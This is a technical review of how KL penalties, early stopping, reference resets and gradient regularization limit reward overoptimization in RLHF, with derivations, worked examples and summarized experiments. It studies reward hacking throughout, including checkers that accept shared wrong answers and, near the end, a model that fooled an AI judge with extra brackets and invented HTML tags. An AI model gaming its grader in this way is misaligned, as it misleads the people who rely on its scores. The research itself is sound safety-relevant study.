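| Win rate against reference summaries | Before preference training | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
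| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by about 8 to 16 points for three of the models and made no real difference for the fourth. Updating DPO's reference had little effect on this task. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because the paper gives no error bars and, oddly, the smaller Pythia model did better than the larger one with resets.

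For Pythia 1B, resets did more than lower β indirectly. The researchers plotted gold reward against divergence from the initial model, and no fixed β they tried matched the runs with resets. In one comparison, β was 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, so the formula predicts the same policy after five stages. By step 1,200, or six stages, the two runs had roughly similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward, so their policies must have differed.

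Another possibility was that β should start high and fall during training. The researchers tested this by keeping the initial model as the reference and using β/i in stage i. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

The schedule is an especially informative comparison. Suppose stage i − 1 had converged exactly. Substituting its optimum for the reference turns the objective of stage i into

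E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_(i−1)) = i × { E[r] − (β/i) × KL(π ‖ π₀) } + constant.

Resets and the schedule would then have the same objective, apart from a factor of i that does not affect which policy is best. Any lasting advantage of resets must therefore come from stages that had not fully converged, or from how the code handled the penalty.

The way the KL penalty was coded may well affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues used their training library's standard KL term, which for GRPO is "k3 as loss", and the optimum under that term does not follow the exponential formula. In the padding example, two k3 stages at β = 0.1 would lead to 87% padding, compared with 80% for a single run at 0.05. Repeating the comparison with the correct gradient would show how much the KL term contributes.

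### Flat regions and reward-model accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues have a different explanation, based on where each stage ends. A policy is in a *flat* region if small changes to its parameters barely affect its expected proxy reward, and in a *sharp* one if they affect it a lot. The gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, is an indicator of sharpness that takes little compute.

The researchers tracked the gradient norm while training Pythia 1B with resets. They also measured sharpness more directly, by making 32 random changes to the parameters and recording the largest drop in proxy reward, and measured how badly the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences between pairs of the policy's summaries.

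At the start of each stage, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. After the reward leveled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's error fell together. The next stage began with a policy whose responses the reward model could score more accurately. The researchers argue that a schedule for β does not hold the policy near the good region reached in the previous stage.

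On this account, the steps after the reward stops rising are valuable because the policy then moves to a flatter region. *Scaling Up RL* recommends resetting at about the time the reward stops rising. Ackermann and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that longer stages gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence, but 400 steps per stage took too much computation for regular use.

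The theory behind the account has two parts. Under certain assumptions, a policy in a flat region gives similar proxy rewards to similar responses. And if the true reward is smooth, meaning that similar responses always have similar true rewards, then a proxy that scores two similar responses very differently must be wrong about how much better one of them is. The paper turns this into a lower bound on the reward model's error:

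excess error ≥ 2 × [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P.

P is the probability that two responses from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. L is the most that the true reward can change per unit of distance, and K must be larger than Lδ. The function σ converts a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one response over the other. If K = 2, Lδ = 0.1 and P = 10%, the reward model's average prediction loss is at least 0.025 higher than it would be with the true reward.

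The proof assumes that the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and that the proxy reward, like the true reward, changes smoothly. Language models choose among discrete tokens, and texts have no obvious distance between them. A smooth true reward is plausible for summaries if distance reflects meaning, but much less plausible for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

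Sharp differences in reward between similar responses imply errors in the proxy, but the proxy can also be wrong in a flat region, where such differences are absent. If a reward model gives every long summary a high score, a policy that writes only long summaries could be in a very flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that seeking flatness could then cause reward hacking, and that a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

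### Penalizing the gradient directly

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it without resets. *Gradient regularization* maximizes

E[r] − γ × ‖∇E[r]‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on the squared gradient norm. The method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the shift, shows how to change the parameters to reduce the norm. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

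The gradient penalty in this objective restricts where the policy can settle, but nothing in the objective keeps the policy near a reference model. The section "Experiments that compare the methods directly" covers the paper's tests of the penalty on instruction-following and grade-school mathematics.

On the summarization task, stronger gradient regularization lowered the reward model's error on the policy's responses, in some runs to below its level before training. Neither a KL penalty nor resets did that. This is better evidence for a link between flatness and accuracy than the pattern within stages, because the researchers changed the regularization deliberately.

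It is less clear that resets work mainly by making the policy flatter. Ackermann and colleagues compared ways of implementing gradient regularization on Pythia 1B, again on summarization, and the best scored 58.4%. If this score measures the same win rate as the main comparison, it is below the 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and far below the 78.1% for resets. These were single runs for checking design choices, perhaps with less tuning or training, so they do not rule out flatness as the main explanation. But resets may have a benefit that gradient regularization lacks, such as keeping the policy near the result of the previous stage.

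## When the methods yield the same policy

Suppose training could set the probability of every response directly, and each step multiplied that probability by a factor that grows with the response's proxy reward. Early stopping, a KL penalty and reference resets would then lead to the same policies. Each step would also be an exact trust-region step. Language-model training departs from this ideal in several ways, each of which can make the methods lead to different policies.

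### The proof

The idealized update, a form of *mirror descent*, is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp[η × r(y)],

where η is the step size and r(y) is the proxy reward, which stays fixed during training. Every step multiplies a response's probability by the same factor, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. After t steps from the reference policy, the result is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp[ηt × r(y)].

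The optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp[r(y)/β]. The two policies are identical when

β = 1/(ηt).

Stopping after t steps with no penalty therefore gives the same policy as a fully converged run with this β, and doubling the steps corresponds to halving β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) checked this on a small arithmetic task, where 400 steps at η = 0.05 reached exactly the optimum for β = 0.05.

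Each step also solves a penalized problem of its own. By the same formula, π_(t+1) is the policy that maximizes

E[r] − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t).

Each step gains as much proxy reward as possible for the distance it moves from the current policy, as an exact trust region requires. If a team fixed a KL limit for each step instead of η, training would pass through the same policies at a different pace. The step sizes would vary, and the matching β would be 1 divided by their sum.

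Resets fit the same pattern, because k converged stages at β match a single run at β/k.

### Three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 70% of the time, a good one 29% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. These responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, respectively. Each row of the table describes one policy and three ways to reach it.

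| Steps at η = 0.1 | Single run with β | Converged stages at β = 2 | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 57.2% | 39.1% | 3.7% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 4 | 10.2% | 31.2% | 58.7% | 2.07 | −0.28 |

True reward peaks at about 0.37 between steps 7 and 8, and from step 13 it is below its starting value. The good response gains probability at first because it starts much more common than the exploit. But each step multiplies the odds of the exploit over the good response by e^0.2, or about 1.22, so the exploit eventually becomes more common.

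All three methods produce this curve, so they cannot differ in true reward at a given KL divergence. Setting β, the number of steps or the number of stages only selects a point on the curve. The methods also respond in the same way to a change in reward scale. If every proxy reward doubled, ten steps and a penalty of β = 1 would both give the policy in the last row.

### Clipping leaves the policy undetermined

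Clipping only approximates a trust region, and in this example the approximation is loose. Suppose PPO treats each response as a single choice and starts from the reference with ε = 0.2. Its objective stops improving once the good response reaches 34.8%, the exploit reaches 1.2% and the ordinary response falls to 56%. These shares add up to 92%, and the other 8% can be split between the good response and the exploit in any way without changing the objective. The exploit's final share could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to 9.2%, depending on the optimizer and the number of gradient steps.

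PPO with a KL penalty toward the previous policy is guaranteed to converge in some settings. Hsu and colleagues point out that replacing the penalty with clipping removes that guarantee.

### Ordinary gradient steps take a different path

Language models are trained by gradient steps on parameters, and the simplest version of this already breaks the equivalence. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or *logit*, for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The multiplicative update raises each logit by η × r(y). A plain gradient step on expected reward instead changes it in proportion to

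π(y) × [r(y) − average reward].

The extra factor π(y) makes the logits of rare responses change slowly. At the start of the example, the average proxy reward is 0.32, so the good response's logit rises at a rate of 0.29 × 0.68 = 0.197, while the exploit's rises at 0.01 × 2.68 = 0.027. Under the multiplicative update, the exploit's logit would rise three times as fast as the good response's.

The table compares the two paths at the same proxy reward, using very small gradient steps.

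| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 nats |
| Plain gradient, stopped early | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.54 nats |

The KL-penalized policy reaches this proxy reward with the least possible divergence from the reference by making the exploit 12 times as likely. The early-stopped policy diverges more but has more than twice the true reward.

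Early stopping works better here only because the exploit is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the exploit 29% of the time and the good response 1% of the time, the exploit's logit would initially rise about 500 times as fast as the good response's. Even in the original example, plain gradient training eventually converges to the exploit, because the exploit has the highest proxy reward.

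The delay can be extremely long. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs single-prompt tasks on which the reference gives the highest-reward response at least one time in six. Plain gradient ascent still needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to come within ε of the maximum reward. Expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls almost to zero, which leaves hardly any gradient to raise it again. The researchers call this *coverage collapse*.

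A KL penalty toward the initial model does not prevent coverage collapse. The penalty has to be weak to permit a near-maximal reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the response with the highest training reward has fallen almost to zero. If that response is an exploit, the collapse delays the damage, but if it is the correct answer, the model may lose an ability it had before training.

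Huang and colleagues prove that reference resets can avoid the collapse in a simplified model where the policy learns only weights on fixed features. A strong penalty makes each stage easy to solve by keeping it close to the latest policy, and the resets let the policy keep improving. The number of steps grows roughly with 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. This may help explain why resets beat a falling β in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiment, though faster progress on the proxy would not by itself raise the gold reward.

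### Equally rewarded responses

The paths also differ when two responses earn the same reward. Under a KL penalty or the multiplicative update, the odds between them never change. Under plain gradient training, Li and colleagues show, the logarithm of their odds changes at the rate

(π₁ − π₂) × (1 − pass rate),

where the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 otherwise, and the pass rate is the probability of an accepted response. The more common response pulls ahead, and the drift slows as the pass rate approaches 1.

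Over a long run, training without a KL penalty can remove all but one way of solving a problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With any positive penalty, it keeps the reference's relative preferences among the strategies that survive training. If the reference uses one valid strategy 50% of the time and another 30% of the time, and training on a single prompt rewards both equally, a tiny penalty leads to shares of about 62% and 38%, whereas with no penalty the second share goes to zero.

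*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a similar result for planning a path through a graph. Training without a penalty can reach perfect accuracy on the training problems while the variety of the model's answers keeps shrinking. A penalty preserves the variety but sometimes lowers accuracy.

### Rewards that change during training

The proof assumes a fixed reward. If the reward changes, the policy produced by the multiplicative update depends on the sum of all rewards used so far, while a policy trained to convergence with a KL penalty depends only on the current reward.

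Suppose a team trains for ten steps at η = 0.1 on the three responses, discovers the exploit, and lowers the exploit's proxy reward from 3 to 0. After ten more steps, the policy still gives the exploit 6.6% of the time. Under the repaired reward, a run with β = 0.5, the penalty that matches twenty steps, would converge to a policy that gives it 0.35% of the time. Without a penalty, the team would have to return to an earlier checkpoint to get a similar result.

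### Tasks with several steps

A language model chooses one token at a time, and an agent may take many actions before it earns a reward. The penalty stays the same in these settings because, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, the penalties for individual choices add up to the KL divergence over whole trajectories, provided that training does not discount later steps.

If training multiplies the probability of each choice by exp(η × value), where the value is the expected reward after that choice, the values change as the policy learns to make later choices better, which complicates the update.

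Suppose an agent first chooses A or B with 50% probability each. A always earns 0.5. B leads to a second choice, which initially earns 1 with 10% probability and otherwise earns nothing. At β = 0.1, the optimal penalized policy chooses B 94% of the time because it also makes the second choice well. But B initially earns only 0.1 on average, so a single step with η = 10 lowers the probability of choosing B to 2%. Ten steps with η = 1, which add up to the same total step size, raise it to 90% because B becomes more valuable as the second choice improves.

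As the steps get smaller still, B's share approaches 94%. When 1/β increases slightly, the log-odds between two choices in the penalized optimum change in proportion to the difference in their current values, and small multiplicative steps make the same change. So if training uses exact values and updates every situation at the same rate, changes in the values break the equivalence only when the steps are large. In practice, training estimates the values from samples and learns little about situations that the policy rarely reaches. At the start, only one trajectory in 20 would show that B can lead to a high reward.

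### Runs that have not converged

β = 1/(ηt) compares a stopped run with a converged one, but real runs with a KL penalty also stop at some point. In the idealized setting, a single formula covers both limits. With the penalty included, each step multiplies a response's probability by

exp{ η × [r(y) − β ln(π_t(y)/π_ref(y))] }.

After t steps the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp[c × r(y)], where

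c = [1 − (1 − ηβ)^t] / β.

Without a penalty, c is ηt after t steps. With a penalty, c levels off at 1/β in a long run. If β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the policy after 14 steps is close to the converged optimum for β = 1, and it needs many more steps to approach the optimum for β = 0.5. The penalty and the stopping time both limit c, and the policy from a short run may depend mostly on the run's length.

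Unfinished stages also matter for resets, because each stage starts from the errors of the last. Huang and colleagues prove that T imperfect stages improve reward at nearly the same guaranteed rate as exact ones if each ends within

1 / [64 × C × T² × ln(eT)]

nats of its own optimum. C is the average number of samples that the initial model needs to produce a best response. For C = 6 and T = 10, the tolerance is about 0.000008 nats. A run could probably exceed this without much harm, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition, but "train until the reward levels off" is a much looser standard.

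The equivalence also requires code that follows the correct gradient of the penalty, and "k3 as loss" doesn't follow it. For the three responses at β = 1, its optimal policy produces the exploit 62% of the time instead of 12%, and true reward is −0.48 instead of 0.35.

### Shared parameters

So far we have assumed that training can change each prompt's response probabilities separately. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so rewarding a response to one prompt also changes the responses to others. *Wrong the Same Way*, published in November 2026, measured how this affects reward hacking.

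If a checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, the KL-optimal formula implies that training multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor. Accepted answers become more common, but the fraction of them that are wrong doesn't change. If 13% of a model's accepted answers are wrong before training, 13% are wrong afterwards, whatever the value of β. The same is true after any number of multiplicative steps.

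Li and colleagues tested whether real training behaves this way, using 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. There are only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of checker errors constant. They measured the *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It was about 0.13 before training.

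They then trained without a KL penalty for 400 steps, with ten random seeds per condition. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 0.974. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and accuracy reached 0.840. That rise in the hack fraction was within the margin of error, but with a learning rate three times higher, the hack fraction rose with every seed, by 0.600 on average. With GRPO it rose by 0.663. With plain gradient descent, the policy converged entirely on the shared wrong answer and accuracy fell to zero.

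Training therefore departed from the KL-optimal mix in both directions. It raises the probability of a wrong answer on problems where the checker accepts it and lowers it on problems where the checker rejects it. Because the parameters are shared, each of these changes affects all problems. Roughly, a wrong answer becomes more common if the checker accepts it in a larger fraction of the attempts that give it than the current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early and decline later. The mix of errors in an early-stopped model can thus depend on when training ended, while a KL-optimal model always has the reference's mix.

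A control experiment, in which each problem had its own copy of the network instead of a shared one, supports this explanation. The hack fraction hardly depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the separate copies reached an accuracy of 0.959.

A KL penalty pulled training back toward the original mix of answers, which hurt accuracy when training had been removing errors. With a different wrong answer for each problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its initial level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Most of this loss probably came from preserving the mix. If 13% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy cannot exceed about 0.87 even when the checker accepts every answer. The rest came from answers that the checker still rejected, because the penalty kept training from raising the pass rate further. With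 a widely shared wrong answer, preserving the original mix would help instead.

The same mechanism affects which checker errors are most urgent to fix. Two patches each removed 64 errors, but one removed a single wrong answer shared by all problems, while the other removed a separate wrong answer from each problem. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the shared-answer patch, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate.

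These experiments are small, and the researchers deliberately taught the model the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. They have not tested whether the rule about shared errors predicts reward hacking in large models.

Cheng and colleagues derive a formula, in a simplified model, for how training on some prompts changes the policy on others. Training multiplies a strategy's probability on a new prompt by one factor for each training prompt. Each factor reflects how much the strategy's probability changed on that training prompt, and it counts more if the two prompts have similar features. A strategy that helps in mathematics can therefore displace one that is needed for another task.

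After 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies in its sampled solutions to 240 questions fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This decline alone does not measure how far the model departed from the KL-optimal policy, which could also have become narrower because some strategies succeed more often than others. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in 16 samples from the original model, though a larger sample might have included it.

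### Penalties and stopping in general

Statisticians compared early stopping with penalties long before language models existed. The *optimization path* is the series of solutions that training without a penalty passes through. The *regularization path* is the series of optimal solutions as the strength of a penalty varies. The two methods are strictly equivalent if the paths contain the same solutions.

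The methods yield the same policy under the multiplicative update because expected reward is a sum of the responses' probabilities weighted by r(y), and these weights stay the same as the policy changes. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2026) proves more generally that, with a constant step size, each point mirror descent reaches minimizes the sum of the linear losses so far plus a penalty on distance from the starting point. For multiplicative updates, that distance is the KL divergence.

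If the loss is curved, the match is usually only approximate. Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018) compared gradient descent with a penalty on squared distance from the starting point in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*. They assumed that the curvature of the loss always lies between two positive limits, and bounded the gap between the two methods' paths. The bound is zero if the limits are equal, which means the loss is equally curved in every direction, and it grows as the limits move apart.

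Suggala and colleagues extended the bound to mirror descent, but their result requires a distance measure with limited curvature. The curvature of KL divergence grows without limit as probabilities approach zero, so the bound depends on where training starts and ends. The bound is likely to be very loose for a language model, which gives almost every possible response a probability close to zero.

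They also found a convex loss for which the two paths end in different places:

f(x, y) = (x + 1)² / (y + 100).

Every point with x = −1 is a minimum. As the penalty weakens, the penalized solution approaches the minimum nearest the starting point, which has the same y. Before reaching x = −1, gradient descent can also lower the loss by increasing y, so it ends at a different minimum. Language-model training also has many solutions with nearly equal reward, so similar differences can arise there.

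Some results guarantee agreement only in the long run. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) covers linear predictors with convex, steadily decreasing losses. If either the gradient descent path or the regularization path converges to a fixed direction, the other converges to the same one. This result has little bearing on early stopping, which depends on the points before convergence.

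The choice of update can matter more than the stopping time. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2020) compares ordinary gradient descent with a version of mirror descent suited to problems where few inputs matter. The simulated regression problem had 100 inputs, only 10 of which affected the outcome. When each method was stopped at its best point, mirror descent's excess error was nearly ten times lower, so no stopping rule could have made gradient descent match it.

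*On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (Qian and Qian, 2019) gives a geometric condition that every optimization path produced by a convex penalty must meet. Its main requirement is that at each point on the path, the straight line back toward any earlier point with a higher loss leads uphill at first. Conversely, if a path meets the condition, some convex penalty reproduces it exactly when the path is made of separate steps, and as closely as desired when it is continuous.

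In the three-response example, expected proxy reward is linear in the probabilities, so any path along which it keeps rising passes the uphill test. Plain gradient training passes this test, even though its policies differ greatly from the KL-penalized ones. Evidence that early stopping acts like some penalty therefore does not show that it acts like a KL penalty.

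## Experiments that compare the methods directly

Language-model training rarely meets the conditions under which the methods give the same results, so only experiments can show how much their differences matter. The claim that a KL penalty acts like early stopping comes from the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. Most later experiments found that the penalty has effects that early stopping doesn't, some helpful and some harmful, but few made exactly the same comparison.

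### Gold reward as the policy moves away

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gold reward, counted from the initial policy's level, closely followed the curve

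R = d × (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. That curve was

R = d × (a − b d),

with its own constants. The divergence under best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats, where n is 60,000.

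The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the initial policy's level at d = e^(a/b), where d is 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value there. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve peaks at 20 nats and returns to the initial level at 148 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.33 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 58, so a KL limit that works for one reward model can be far too tight for a slightly better one. Policy size mattered much less, with gold reward peaking at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one.

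### The penalty sweep

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying only the penalty strength. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off earlier, but runs that reached the same divergence had about the same gold reward. A team could therefore have matched the gold reward and divergence at any point in a penalized run by training without a penalty and stopping at the right time.

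At the same divergence, the penalized runs earned more proxy reward than the early-stopped ones, so the policies must have been different even though their gold rewards were equal. The higher proxy reward is expected, since the optimum under a KL penalty earns the most proxy reward possible for its divergence, and an early-stopped policy generally doesn't. Surprisingly, the extra proxy reward did not increase gold reward. That can't be true for every proxy, because with a perfect one, gold reward would rise too.

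When a reader asked about the gap, one of the researchers guessed that a run with a stronger penalty takes many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that the policy may exploit the proxy further during those steps. If so, the gap might disappear with a good enough reward model. The researchers had not measured how far a penalized policy was from one stopped early.

They trusted this result less than their others because they had seen some evidence that the curves stop overlapping under other training settings, though they had also seen the overlap in other environments.

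PPO complicates the comparison because it limits each policy update even when the KL penalty is zero. Gao and colleagues say that this limit makes the policy diverge from the initial model much more slowly, and that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why. Clipping may have slowed the spread of rare exploits in particular, but it could do so only if training took more than one gradient step per batch. Repeating the sweep with one step per batch would show how much of the "unpenalized" runs' good performance came from PPO's limit on updates.

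### Early-stopped runs that gained from a penalty

Adding a penalty to runs that already stop early tests whether the penalty does more than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues did roughly this on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, and searched for the best strength of each method at each model size. GPT-4.1 nano served as the gold model, supplying the preferences used to train the reward model and later judging the policies' responses against reference responses.

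| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With a KL penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| With gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Adding the KL penalty to early stopping improved results by 4 to 9 points. For the smallest model, early stopping alone gave no improvement over the starting point. Resets had done clearly better than a fixed reference on the summarization task, but here they did about as well, and worse at 3 billion parameters.

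This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding. If gold reward depended only on divergence, and a stopped run and a penalized run both passed through the best divergence, their best checkpoints would be equally good. Differences in setup may explain the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so clipping did not restrain their unpenalized runs. They also used "k3 as loss", while Gao and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward.

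Luck in tuning may also account for part of the gap. The other methods got more attempts because an unpenalized run has no strength to tune, and picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. With five equally good settings and a standard deviation of 2 points, the inflation is about 2.3 points. That could explain much of the 4-point gain at 0.5 billion parameters but is a poor explanation for the gain at 3 billion. At 1.5 billion, the researchers also repeated the whole pipeline with three initial policies and reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty and resets by the most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

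Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether training needs the reference model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using an ordinary KL penalty in some runs and an entropy bonus in others. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses but doesn't tie it to any earlier model. At a learning rate that suited the KL-penalized runs, the runs with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimized at all three model sizes, regardless of how large the bonus was.

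Lowering the learning rate helped some of these models. At a tenth of the original rate, the 1-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, and the smaller one did just as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model ended up no better than it had started, even at a twentieth of the original rate. Very tight PPO clipping did not fix this either. With a KL penalty, the same model trained well at the full rate.

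Limiting how fast the policy changed therefore only sometimes substituted for limiting how far it moved from the reference model. Each configuration was run only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün also did not set out to compare the best checkpoint of each run, so early stopping might have closed some of the gap. In the earlier experiment with Clipping-Free Policy Optimization, changing the update rule mattered more than removing the KL penalty.

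### Stopping when responses become outliers

The AlpacaFarm runs used the judge's verdicts to decide when to stop, but these are expensive to collect throughout training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead stop training when a specially trained reward model flags too many responses as unusual.

This model first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, 128 or 256 of them, and then predicts the reward from the list alone. Training rewards it for predicting human preferences and penalizes it for keeping any other information about the response. The researchers call this an information bottleneck. Detection then takes four steps:

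1. Compress many responses from the initial policy, and record the average and the spread of the resulting lists.
2. Compress the current policy's responses and measure how far each one lies from that average. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift for more if it is in a direction where the initial responses hardly vary.
3. Flag any response whose distance would be exceeded by fewer than 1% of the initial responses. If the lists follow a normal distribution with 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 for initial responses, and the cutoff is about 168.
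4. Track the share of responses flagged. A sharp rise is the signal to stop.

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses were consistently outliers, and the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose steeply. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representations were not a reliable sign of hacking.

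An earlier version of the detector, in *InfoRM* (2024), includes an explicit stopping rule. It finds clusters among the current policy's compressed responses and adds up their distances from the nearest initial responses, giving larger clusters more weight. Training stops when this total changes between two checks by much more than its average change so far.

Miao and colleagues tested early stopping on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy trained against an ordinary reward model. Stopping on the outlier signal produced higher win rates than a KL penalty on both AlpacaFarm and a set of requests for help, as judged by GPT-4. They tuned the penalty by trying eight strengths from 0.0001 to 1. They argue that the penalty restricts the policy too tightly at the level of individual tokens.

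The choice of test sets favored stopping, though. Elsewhere, the paper compares the same kind of policy, with and without a KL penalty, head-to-head against one trained on the bottleneck reward model. The scores below count a tie as half a win.

| Score against the same opponent | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| AlpacaFarm | 30.3% | 37.4% |
| Harmful requests | 22.0% | 46.8% |
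| PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset | 21.1% | 42.5% |

The penalty lowered the score on requests for help and roughly doubled it on the two safety sets, where hacking was more common. The early stopping experiment covered only the first two rows. Early stopping may also have beaten the penalty on harmful requests, but the evidence for that is modest because its win came where the penalty was weakest.

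The table also shows that the same penalty strength can be too strong for some prompts and about right for others in a single run. Early stopping has a similar problem because all prompts share one checkpoint.

Like a KL budget, the outlier signal measures distance from the initial policy, but in a space meant to reflect what people care about. It could flag a new kind of good answer or miss a flaw that the initial model already had. A team must also train the second reward model, which it could simply use as the reward. Miao and colleagues also use it this way, and in some runs they subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward in place of a KL penalty. On Llama 2, that version won 57.0% and lost 13.0% of its comparisons with the KL-penalized version on requests for help. On harmful requests, it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%, with the rest tied.

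### Programmed checks and AI judges

In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the effect of the KL penalty depended on how the answers were graded. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In one set of runs, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave separate credit for the right format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5.

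| Accuracy on GSM8K | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing, probably because the smaller model started out nearly always wrong and had to move further from the reference model. Any policy that raises its average probability of a correct answer from 3.0% to 52.1% must have a KL divergence of at least 1.15 nats from the starting model, while going from 37.5% to 72.9% can take as little as 0.26 nats. In the multiplication experiment described earlier, a penalty lowered accuracy partly for another reason, by preserving errors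 that training would have removed.

With the AI judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty and ended far below its starting accuracy. The researchers examined the smaller model's responses and found that it had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on the test questions peaked early and then fell.

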